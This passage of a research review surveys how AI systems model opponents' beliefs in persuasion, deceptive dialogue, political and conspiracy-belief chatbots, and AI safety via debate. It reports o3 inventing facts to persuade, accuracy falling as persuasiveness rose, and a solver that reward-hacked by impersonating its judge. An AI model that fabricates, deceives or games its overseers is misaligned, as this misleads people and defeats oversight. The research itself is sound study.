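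Earlier models showed the same weakness. OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, won 78 per cent of its revealed games, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, won about 70 per cent. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are not reasoning models, won 20 per cent or less even in the revealed condition. All of these models did about equally badly in the hidden condition. The 2025 paper gives figures from 10 to 20 per cent for o1-preview's hidden score, which was not significantly above 10 per cent, the researchers' generous estimate of chance.

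The human average of 29 per cent is also low, and individual results varied widely. Some people never persuaded the program in up to five attempts, while others succeeded every time. Moore and colleagues suspect that many participants found the instructions hard to take in.

The people who succeeded tended to ask before they argued. In the 2025 study, people stated an average of 0.5 facts in their first message, while o1-preview stated 2.3. People asked about everything the target knew and liked in about 40 per cent of games, and no model did so in more than 23 per cent. People's success rate also rose from zero after one message to 29 per cent after eight, while the models did about as well with one message as with eight.

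o3 asked more questions than this might suggest, 4.7 per hidden game compared with people's 6.1, but a late question is of little use. In one game that the 2026 paper prints, o3 opens by praising proposal A because it will speed up development and increase public trust. Several messages later, it asks about the target's preferences and learns that the target dislikes both. It can't take those facts back, so it argues that faster progress would bring regulation sooner, which has no effect on a program with fixed preferences. An official could make the same mistake by promising the resident more buses on her street before learning that she hates the noise.

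Moore and colleagues tested whether different instructions would help o1-preview. A hint to ask questions did little. When the prompt included a complete example of a successful game, the model won 60 per cent of hidden games. When the format forced it to choose on each turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, it won 80 per cent, about as many as when it could see the target's views. These figures come from only 20 games each, but they suggest that o1-preview could use the answers once it asked for them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 also asked more questions under the new instructions, in some cases in every game, but they didn't win more often. They seem to have lacked both the ability to ask unprompted and the ability to use the answers.

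The 2026 paper takes o3's failure as a sign that the model matches patterns instead of modelling how beliefs cause behaviour, but also lists other explanations. o3 may have trouble planning over many steps or tracking what it has already disclosed. It may expect a more helpful partner than the program. GPT-4o, which had to recognise the facts in each message, also made mistakes. In a check of 74 messages, it missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed something. These errors may have lowered every persuader's score, but they can't easily explain why o3 did so well in the revealed condition.

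### How o3 persuades people anyway

The second and third experiments replaced the program with people. In the second, each human target received a set of preferences to act on and could earn a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit them. In the third, the targets used their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table shows how often each persuader won.

| Target | People, revealed | People, hidden | o3, revealed | o3, hidden |
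|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 22% | 29% | 65% | 6% |
| People with assigned preferences | 35% | 34% | 66% | 51% |
| People with their own preferences | 54% | 37% | 94% | 43% |

When the targets were people, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, even when it could not see the target's views. Its lead was significant in both experiments when those views were revealed, but in neither when they were hidden.

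o3 did this while asking almost nothing. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, it asked an average of 0.4 questions and stated 4.4 facts, while people asked 1.6 questions and stated 1.9 facts. Oddly, o3 asked more questions (2.2 per game) when it already had the answers.

To find out whether o3 had nevertheless chosen the right facts, the researchers calculated how the program would have responded to the information in each conversation. In the hidden games with assigned preferences, o3's messages and the human persuaders' messages would each have persuaded the program 2 per cent of the time. Most of the persuasion by both o3 and people must therefore have come from something other than well-chosen facts.

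*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* considers several explanations. The program refuses to move when two proposals tie, but a person may go along with the persuader if they lose nothing by it, which accounts for some of the difference. The human targets almost never chose a proposal that was worse for them than the program's choice would have been, and in 19 per cent of games they chose a better one, so they weren't simply making mistakes.

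A human target might also reveal a preference unprompted, for example by asking which option is best for the environment. But if the persuaders had used such clues to choose their facts, those facts should have convinced the program too.

Persuaders may also have changed what the targets cared about, especially in the third experiment, where nobody had told the targets what to value. The paper's statistics give little support to its other suggestion, that people may tolerate or even be impressed by a large volume of information. After accounting for the type of persuader, longer messages were associated with less success in the second experiment, and the number of different facts made no clear difference in either experiment.

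The printed conversations suggest another explanation. In one about ocean energy, o3 tells a person that its proposal will use slow turbines with textured frames that act as artificial reefs, and will give 2 per cent of revenue to restoring kelp and coral. The game specifies only whether a proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect each of three things, so o3 must have invented these details. The person chose o3's proposal. Moore and colleagues' program would have ignored the turbines, but a human listener may well have found them reassuring.

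The exact percentages are uncertain because the researchers excluded many games. They left out any game in which the target's first choice didn't fit the target's preferences, since the puzzle no longer worked as designed. In the third experiment this removed 125 of o3's 166 completed games. The 94 per cent figure comes from 17 wins in 18 games. With the excluded games restored, seeing the target's views no longer made a significant difference to o3's results, but o3 was significantly more persuasive than people in both conditions.

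In the second experiment, neither o3 nor the human persuaders did significantly better when they could see the target's views. An accurate opponent model determined whether the persuader won when the target was a program that responded only to the right facts, but it mattered less when the targets were people, who also responded to other things.

### Debating without following the argument

A persuader might also change someone's mind without understanding the structure of an argument. For *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) collected 51 informal debates, mostly between a person and ChatGPT or GPT-4 Turbo, both current in 2024. In the main set-up, GPT-4 Turbo followed rules for educational debate and wrote down its interpretation of the other side's position and strategy before each turn.

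Fifteen people then listened to audio versions, which removed any clues from typing and spelling. The five who didn't know that AI was involved reported changing their position 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 34 per cent for the two groups who did know. But when listeners rated their agreement with the topic before and after, the informed groups showed no change and the uninformed group changed only slightly. The 62 per cent figure therefore probably overstates how much listeners' opinions changed.

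To test comprehension, de Wynter and Yuan had four models from 2024 and early 2025 label the debates. For each argument, the models had to judge whether the speaker gave reasons, whether the reasons were relevant and consistent, and whether the speaker answered counterarguments. Five professional annotators who did the same task had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.86 with each other. No model had a kappa above 0.6 with them on any question, and some scored zero. The models were also less consistent. People named the debater whose arguments they had scored higher as the winner 73 per cent of the time, while the models did so 55 per cent of the time on average.

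De Wynter and Yuan conclude that successful argument does not require understanding. Their evidence is indirect, because the models that labelled the debates, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, had not taken part in them. A model may also follow an argument well enough to answer it but apply a labelling scheme differently from trained annotators. Still, the result is a reason for caution about systems such as ARGUS, in which a language model has to identify the weak points of an argument before it can predict objections.

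### Newer models and planned beliefs

The published MindGames results stop at o3, which is now an old model. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested some later models on a task without conversation. The model controls a small world of rooms, objects and characters, and has to give the characters particular beliefs by moving them and the objects. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, it could bring them both there, send Liam out and then move Ava elsewhere. Harder versions involve beliefs about beliefs, or up to three goals at once.

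GPT-5 (August 2025) succeeded in about 80 per cent of 600 tasks and was the only model to do better than the human participants. When the goal included a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) did about as well as people, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse. Both models and people found false beliefs harder than true ones, because they had to control what a character doesn't see. GPT-5's results also varied more than people's when the same puzzles were given a different setting, such as a hospital or a wedding reception.

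This is progress in planning, but the task resembles the revealed condition of MindGames more than the hidden one. The characters believe what they witness and move only when directed, so the model can work out every belief from its own actions, without having to ask anyone what they think.

### Hide-and-seek with a known mind

In *Beyond Successful Play* (October 2026), Xie, Zhao and Wilson tested inference more directly, using a game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. In each round, both players choose a place at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they differ, and the hider's score is the reverse.

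The model's opponents are three programs that reason at different depths. The simplest learns how often the model has picked each place. The second assumes the model is also learning about it, and the third assumes the model is reasoning about a learner. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) cites evidence that people adjust their depth of reasoning to suit their opponent.

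Because the opponent is a program, the researchers know its belief in every round, meaning the probability it assigns to the model choosing each place. They also know the probability that the opponent will choose each place. They can therefore score the model separately on its payoff, its forecast of the opponent's choice and its estimate of the opponent's belief.

Players with the same game score can differ widely in how accurately they predict an opponent. Suppose the opponent will choose the first hiding place with probability 0.6. Seekers that forecast 0.55 and 0.95 will both look there and earn the same points, although their squared errors are 0.0025 and 0.1225. A player can also win by exploiting an opponent's habit, without any idea of what the opponent believes.

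This happened with Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model that also played the persuadee in ToMAP. Xie and colleagues trained it on examples of winning moves. Against the deepest of the three opponents, the untrained model lost an average of 13.5 points over 50 rounds as seeker and 14.4 as hider. After training, it gained 2.3 points as seeker and lost only 1.2 as hider. A version that also learned to write out the opponent's strategy and next move improved in both roles as well. But that version's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 0.5. Its estimates of the opponent's beliefs were also worse than that constant guess.

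GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from earlier in 2026, was good at using an opponent's beliefs to choose an action. In 54 decisions from six recorded matches, it received either its own estimate of the opponent's belief or the true one. It chose the best action 36 times (66.7 per cent) with its own estimates and 52 times (96.3 per cent) with the true beliefs, and its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015.

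The improvement came from the content of the beliefs, not merely from having a number in the prompt. GPT-5.4's choices lost it an average of 0.30 more points per round when it received beliefs from other matches than when it received the true ones. With its own estimates, it lost 0.19 more points than with the true beliefs, so its estimates were somewhat better than beliefs from the wrong match.

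GPT-5.4 did poorly when it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from past moves. In a larger test of 24 matches, the average squared error of its belief reports was 0.027, more than twice the 0.013 it would have got by always answering 0.5. Asking it to report a belief before making a forecast lowered the forecast error from 0.064 to 0.059, which could easily be chance. A predictor that Xie and colleagues had trained for this task reached an error of 0.019 from the same moves, so the moves contained usable information, though GPT-5.4 had no comparable practice.

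GPT-5.4 could not reliably work out an unknown opponent's belief from behaviour. Arithmetic was not the obstacle, because when the prompt included the opponent's exact rules, the model calculated the probability of the opponent's next move almost perfectly in 52 of 54 cases.

Hide-and-seek also makes it very easy to act on an opponent's belief. If the hider expects the model to look in the first location, the hider will tend to choose the second, so the model should look there. An argument has no such simple rule, which may be one reason ToMAP's untrained persuader gained nothing from the predictions in its prompt. Other possible reasons are that the persuader was a far smaller model and that the predictions were often wrong.

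Training can make a model too dependent on supplied information. After Qwen2.5-7B had learned to forecast with the opponent's type and settings in its prompt, removing them raised its error from 0.012 to 0.052. Xie and colleagues then trained two copies further, one with the extra information in every example and the other with it in only half. Without this information, the second copy's error was about a third lower than the first's (0.034 compared with 0.049), but its forecasts of the simplest opponent became worse. Developers of a system like ToMAP could try the same method by leaving the predictions out of some training prompts.

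### Beliefs that limit what a system may say

A good estimate of what someone believes helps only if the system uses it. *BEDA*, from December 2025, describes a system that uses such estimates to decide which facts it may mention. The system starts with a list of possible facts, and a small trained classifier estimates from the conversation whether each one is true and whether the other side knows it.

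The system can make two kinds of move. An adversarial move brings up something the other side doesn't know, so the fact must meet two conditions:

P(the fact is true) ≥ 1 − ε

P(the other side does not know it) ≥ 1 − ε

Here *ε* is the largest risk of error that the system accepts. If *ε* is 0.1, the system must be at least 90 per cent sure on both points. An alignment move keeps to common ground, so it reverses the second condition, and the system must be equally sure that the other side knows the fact. The language model then writes a message about a fact that meets both conditions.

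In one test, a homeowner tries to mislead a burglar about which of two containers holds a valuable watch. In one example, the watch is in a resin container. The burglar doesn't know that a noise is coming from it, so the homeowner mentions the noise to make the container seem suspicious, and the burglar opens the other one. With GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from April 2025, the homeowner succeeded 52.7 per cent of the time without estimates of the burglar's beliefs and 73.3 per cent with them.

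The researchers also gave the system random beliefs, much as Han and colleagues gave ToMAP random attitudes. Across seven language models, random beliefs raised the homeowner's success rate by an average of about 2 points, and estimated beliefs raised it by about 11. Accuracy mattered much more here than for ToMAP, where most of the benefit remained when the attitudes were random. The difference makes sense, because a fact can mislead the burglar in this way only if he doesn't already know it, while a good answer to an objection may help whether or not the persuadee holds the objection firmly.

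An earlier system, MindDial, puts all its belief estimates in the prompt and leaves their use up to the language model. Researchers tested whether putting the estimates in the prompt is enough, using a cooperative game in which two players each have a list of friends and must find the one they share.

| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| No belief estimates | 10.7% | 75.0% |
| Random beliefs | 14.3% | 75.1% |
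| MindDial | 24.3% | 76.0% |
| BEDA | 41.1% | 82.5% |

With GPT-4, MindDial's belief estimates worked barely better than random ones, while BEDA's improved results by 7.5 points over using no estimates. Both methods' estimates helped GPT-3.5, but BEDA's helped more. GPT-4o-mini gained only 1.6 points from BEDA, and Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.4.

BEDA's rule would also work for a persuader choosing which objections to raise. Weston found that raising unfamiliar objections did harm, so the official's system could mention an objection only when it has strong evidence that the resident has already thought of it.

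That evidence would be harder to get in a real argument than in these games. BEDA starts with a complete list of relevant facts, and its classifier was trained on conversations in which the researchers knew exactly what each side believed. The classifier was right about 90 per cent of the time in the burglar and mutual-friend games, but only 74 per cent of the time in a negotiation over camping supplies, where it had to estimate each side's preferences.

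## Chatbots that are told a person's reasons before they argue

A system can ask people what they believe instead of inferring it. In several large experiments, people wrote down an opinion and their reasons for it, and a chatbot received this text before sending its first argument. The results roughly indicate how much a counterclaim predictor could help if it always predicted the right objections. Other experiments gave the model different information, such as a person's attitude on a numerical scale or traits like age and political party.

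### Answering a believer's own reasons

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested the method on Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. They suspected that standard debunking texts fail because believers in the same theory rely on different evidence. For example, someone who doubts the moon landings because the flag seems to wave needs to hear about the rod along its top edge, but that fact won't help a doubter who has never thought about the flag.

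Each participant described a theory and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo summarised this in one statement, and the participant rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The model then received the explanation as the opening message of a conversation, along with the rating and an instruction to change the participant's mind. The conversation lasted three rounds, or about eight minutes. A control group talked with the model about an unrelated subject.

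In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

Costello and colleagues questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in their beliefs since just after the conversation. Even if everyone who dropped out had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The effect lasted unusually long, but participants weren't given a counter-argument later, as they were in Lumsdaine and Janis's study. The follow-up therefore can't show how well the new opinion would hold up in an argument with a committed believer.

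These figures come from the original analysis, which contained mistakes. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern*, published in the journal *Science* in June 2026, describes inconsistent screening of participants and stray rows in the paper's public data. The corrected archive, Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Data from*, has 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190, and still shows a fall in belief of about 20 per cent. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

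### Removing one ingredient at a time

The original experiments compared the full treatment with an irrelevant chat, so they couldn't show which part of the treatment worked. The model was given the person's reasons, but it also supplied many facts, wrote politely and at length, and may have seemed neutral because it was a machine.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed these features one at a time in *Just the Facts*. Their first study had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4.

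| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Model informs and does not try to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know that the model will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| Model uses no evidence, counterargument or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed clearly from the standard one. Without evidence, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. Of its opening messages, 91 per cent included a request to think about the people affected by the event, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

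A second study, with 903 participants and GPT-5.2, replaced the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's belief. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message, 14.6 after a full conversation and 1.4 after a chat about something else. After adjustment for starting beliefs and the control group, the message had an estimated 79 per cent of the conversation's effect (plausible range 58 to 101 per cent). So a writer who knows a reader's reasons can achieve much of what a conversation achieves. This is encouraging for systems like ARGUS, although ARGUS has to guess the reasons.

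The experiments could reliably detect only large differences. In the first study, a feature had to account for more than half of the standard effect to be detected, so rapport or apparent neutrality may still help a little. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the method also worked when participants thought the AI was human, which is further evidence that the messenger matters little.

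*Just the Facts* is strong evidence that argument matters, but it does not separate the influence of facts from that of answering the person's reasons. The instruction that weakened the effect ruled out counterargument and reasoning as well as evidence, so the model could no longer answer those reasons in any substantial way. Every version of the conversation also concerned a belief that the participant had just described. Costello and colleagues suggest that future experiments vary personalisation and the amount of evidence separately.

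The shorter replies contained about 18 factual claims per conversation, compared with 26 in the standard version, and worked at least as well. This suggests that finding the right evidence for a person may matter more than giving them a lot of it.

### A list of facts and a conversation

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the days after two shootings: the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants held conspiracy beliefs about one of these events. Some talked with a model that argued against their theory, others read a fixed list of known facts about the event, and a third group discussed an unrelated subject with the model.

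| Belief in the participant's own theory | Trump (472 people) | Kirk (1,042 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fall after the conversation, compared with the unrelated chat | 6.95 | 7.48 |
| Extra fall after the conversation, compared with the list of facts | 5.60 | 6.48 |

Subtracting one row from the other shows that the list of facts, which did not address anyone's reasons, lowered belief by only about one point more than the unrelated chat.

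The rest of the effect may not come only from answering people's reasons, because the list also lacked arguments. A neutral summary of the police investigation doesn't explain why a particular theory is unlikely. In the Trump conversations, where little was known about the gunman, the model's replies often included the argument that unanswered questions are not evidence of a plot. A fairer comparison would use a list of arguments against the most common theories.

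The effects on later beliefs were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. Participants who had argued with the model had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about this second incident. In the Kirk experiment, the conversation had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later church shooting in Michigan, but general conspiracy beliefs were 3.3 points lower. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) similarly found that conversations with a chatbot reduced belief in false claims but did not make people better at judging new ones, so an answer to one objection may not help with a different one.

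A chatbot can also try to fit its argument to a person's values, as ARGUS does. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested this on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. One version tailored its information to the person, and the other tailored its arguments to the person's values. Both reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. Both versions also addressed the participant's specific claim, so the result doesn't show that tailoring to values alone would be enough.

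### Telling the model who someone is

Demographic traits are easier to obtain than reasons, but they are much less useful for choosing an argument. If the official knows that a resident is 45, has a job and votes for a particular party, he still has to guess whether she is worried about the bus.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested whether knowing such traits makes a debater more persuasive in short online debates. Their 900 participants each debated a person or GPT-4 about an issue such as school uniforms. The researchers assigned each participant a side, which the participant did not necessarily agree with. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before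 and after the debate.

GPT-4 with participants' personal data raised the odds of their agreeing more with their opponent's side by 81.2 per cent, compared with human opponents who had no such data. Without the data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents did no better when they had the data.

Because of a calculation error, the paper originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it, and this result became well-known evidence for personalised persuasion. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected difference as a 48.7 per cent increase in the odds, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a 2.9 per cent decrease to a 127.6 per cent increase (*P* = 0.07). The data may have helped a lot or not at all. The experiment is still evidence that GPT-4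 with personal data can persuade better than an ordinary human opponent, but it can't show that the data was the reason.

Studies of written messages also disagree. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages matched to readers' psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, defend their finding that political messages tailored to demographic traits were no more persuasive, but stress that they tested one model with one kind of prompt. A review in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the evidence on personalisation conflicting. Some of the conflict may come from treating different kinds of information as the same. A personality profile might help a writer choose a tone without revealing any of the reader's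 objections. Personality and demographic data did little to help Hadoux and colleagues' chatbot on student fees.

### Political persuasion on a large scale

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative test of personalisation, and by far the largest. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Before the conversation, participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale and explained their view in writing. The researchers then decided at random whether the model would use personal information. Participants rated their agreement again after the conversation.

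The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to put the participant's starting attitude and written reasons in the model's prompt. The second was to train models on conversations that included this information and details such as age, education, ideology and party. The third was to train a reward model, given the same personal information, to predict how much a possible reply would change the participant's opinion. With this method, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies on each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted change.

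The table compares the average gain from personalisation with the gains from other changes.

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's original training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model (open-source models) | 2.32 |
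| Conversation instead of a single message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

Personalisation helped, but by less than one point with every method. For comparison, a model simply told to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points on average.

The gain is surprisingly small after the conspiracy experiments, but Hackenburg and colleagues measured something different, the benefit of having information before a conversation starts. A chatbot without that information could still read each objection as the participant raised it, and the average conversation lasted seven turns. The 0.43-point gain therefore suggests, as McGuire's experiment did, that a persuader loses little by waiting to hear a person's reasons during the conversation, not that answering those reasons is nearly useless.

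The value of knowing a person's reasons in advance may also depend on the subject. Arguments about taxes or immigration are familiar, so a language model can probably guess many of a person's reasons from the issue alone. A conspiracy believer may rely on an obscure detail that the model would not address unless told about it, so advance knowledge should help more there. It should also help more in a single message than in a conversation, because the reader has no chance to object. The estimate of 0.43 points covers only conversations.

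The study's simplest method gave the chatbot a person's attitudes and reasons together, and the other methods added demographic traits, so the results can't show which input produced the small gain. They do make it unlikely that any of the three would make a chatbot much more persuasive in a political conversation.

One of the eight strategies, deep canvassing, instructs the model to draw out the person's views before arguing. It persuaded people significantly less than the basic instruction to be persuasive. This fits the MindGames results, in which o3 persuaded people while asking them almost nothing.

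The reward model is a kind of opponent model, although unlike ToMAP's predictors it doesn't identify objections. Choosing replies with it clearly helped the open-source models, but the gain for the leading commercial models was only 0.63 points. Most of this benefit seems to come from predicting what persuades people in general, because adding personal information to the forecast made little difference. Choosing replies this way also led the open-source models to make more factual claims, which may explain the gain.

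### More facts and less accuracy

The number of factual claims a chatbot made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points in persuasion. Chatbots instructed to use evidence made the most claims and were the most persuasive, while those instructed to tell stories or appeal to moral values did worse.

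If the same rate of 0.30 points per claim applied to conspiracy beliefs, the shorter replies in *Just the Facts*, which had 8.5 fewer claims per conversation, should have lost about 2.6 points. They gained 2.7 points instead, and the plausible range, from a loss of 1.5 to a gain of 6.9, excludes a loss that large. The comparison is rough because the 0.30 rate comes from comparing different strategies, not longer and shorter versions of the same one. Still, it suggests that the number of claims matters less when the facts answer something the person has said.

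The models made less accurate claims when they were more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims when instructed to use evidence, compared with 78 per cent under the other instructions. The models made about 22 claims in each of the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to be most persuasive, and almost 30 per cent of those claims were inaccurate.

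The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that produces many factual claims may run out of true ones.

False claims probably help persuasion more when little true evidence supports a position. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 people who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Telling the models to use only accurate information made their arguments for conspiracies much weaker. A later correction also reversed the increase in belief, at least when the evidence was against the claim.

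Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI might surpass even elite human persuaders because it can produce information almost instantly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since tested models against groups that included champion debaters and found the models more persuasive. A system can evidently persuade people very well without a detailed forecast of the person it is talking to.

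### Separating answers from facts

None of these experiments separates the effect of answering predicted objections from the effect of supplying more facts. The conspiracy chatbots received people's actual reasons, so they didn't have to predict them. The political study varied whether the model received people's reasons, but a reply to those reasons may also contain more or better facts.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI argued for a particular ranking of options. It gave everyone equivalent information, but for some participants it also adapted its case to their personal context. Those participants moved closer to its ranking. They also reported feeling more influenced, but noticing the influence didn't prevent it. Personalisation can therefore add influence without adding facts, although relating information to someone's circumstances differs from answering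 an objection.

Any such experiment also needs a control chatbot that doesn't adapt to the person. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people considered a fictional situation about which they had no prior opinions, and an assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. People tended to follow the assistant over the expert even when it wasn't personalised. They had no existing objections to answer, so the assistant must have persuaded them in some other way.

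A direct test could hold the number of facts constant and change whose objections the chatbot answers. For the driving charge, residents would write down their reasons for opposing it. The chatbot would then send each resident one message answering her own reasons, those of another opponent chosen at random, or reasons predicted by a language model. If answers to residents' own reasons were no more persuasive than answers to a stranger's, improving the predictions would have little point. If they were much more persuasive, the results for the predicted reasons would show how much of that advantage a system could get without asking residents for theirs.

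## What anticipating the opponent does in debate before a judge

In a debate before a judge, a system anticipates its opponent in order to persuade the judge, as TreeDebater does to persuade an audience. AI researchers study such debates as a way for people to oversee systems whose work they can't fully check.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is a zero-sum game in which two models each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may know far less than either model, decides which one gave the most true and useful information.

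The debate proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is right, a debater that lies gives its opponent an easy way to win, so training models to win should also make them honest. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) adds a rule from the original proposal that judges automatically vote against a debater caught in a lie. Under that rule, the best debaters would never lie. Neither model has to defend a false answer, because both may give the same answer.

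### Looking for the best reply

In an example from Irving and colleagues, two models debate where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and he wins if Alice has no answer. Without the express service, Bali would have lost despite its initial appeal, so Bob needs to think of the passport before he names Bali.

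If each side makes only one statement, Alice can be sure of winning when

∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Here *q* is the question, *x* is Alice's statement, *y* is Bob's reply, and *H* is the judge's verdict, which is 1 if Alice wins. In words, Alice can make a statement that wins whatever Bob replies. TreeDebater's strength score is based on similar reasoning.

This calculation requires knowing what Bob could say, but not what he usually says. Modelling a particular opponent adds information about what that opponent usually says, which can change which argument is best. Suppose two AI models debate before the councillors whether the driving charge will cut traffic. The first model can open with a careful forecast or an exaggerated one. The table gives invented figures for its chance of winning.

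| Opening | Opponent accepts the figures | Opponent checks the figures |
|---|---|---|
| Careful forecast | 60% | 55% |
| Exaggerated forecast | 90% | 10% |

If the model trains only against an opponent that accepts every figure, it will learn to exaggerate and will win 90 per cent of those debates. It will also lose 90 per cent of its debates against an opponent that checks the figures. The careful forecast wins less often against the first opponent, but its chance of winning never falls below 55 per cent.

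If *p* is the probability that the opponent checks, the two openings are equally good when

0.60 − 0.05p = 0.90 − 0.80p

which gives *p* = 0.4. A debater that knows its opponent checks less often than this does better by exaggerating. But checking always improves the opponent's chances, so a competent opponent will check, and the careful forecast is the optimal opening. In this example, an accurate model of a weak opponent makes the debater more effective against that opponent, but also more brittle and less honest.

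A debater could also study records of earlier debates, as Hadjinikolis and colleagues' system does. Irving and colleagues argue that these records don't change optimal play, because in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a debater can do at least as well by treating each debate separately. But real opponents make mistakes, so studying their records can still help.

### Training against an opponent that also learns

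Irving and colleagues suggest training a model against a copy of itself, so that its opponent improves as it does. They worry that training could cycle. Both debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Keeping a pool of opponents from different stages of training sometimes prevents this.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training at Google DeepMind, using mathematics problems. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that said the answer was correct, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers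 knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic trained alongside it, the solver reached 74.7 per cent accuracy, compared with a peak of 72.6 per cent without one, and then stayed near its highest level.

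In preliminary experiments, critics that did not learn gave results similar to or worse than those with no critic. The solver may have found ways to get past a fixed critic, much as the model in the driving-charge example learned to exaggerate. Kenton and colleagues don't report enough detail to establish this.

They also matched solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Both roles improved at first and seemed to level off about 40 per cent of the way through, and there was no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues feared. This is encouraging evidence for training against an opponent that adapts, but it doesn't show that either model made explicit predictions about the other, since the training rewarded only the verdict.

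### Modelling the judge

A debater can also model what the judge already believes, finds convincing or fails to check. An honest debater needs to do some of this, because a correct proof won't win if the judge can't follow it. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and it learned to do so well. Another critic, trained to convince the judge of the true verdict, improved only slowly.

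But a debater rewarded for winning has no reason to use its knowledge of the judge only for honest explanation. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) calls the distance between a debate's outcome and the true answer "debate error". Anticipating the opponent's best reply should reduce this error if lies are easy to refute, because the debater will expect a false claim to fail. Knowing the judge's opinions can increase it. If a councillor is convinced that the charge will ruin the shops, a debater may win by agreeing with him, whatever the evidence on sales. Irving and colleagues discuss this danger as belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits one's existing beliefs.

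The experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" shows the strength and the weakness of a debater that knows its judge. The judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Before each move, a player simulated the rest of the game 10,000 times, using the judge itself to determine the winner. Each player therefore anticipated its opponent's replies and had a perfect model of the judge.

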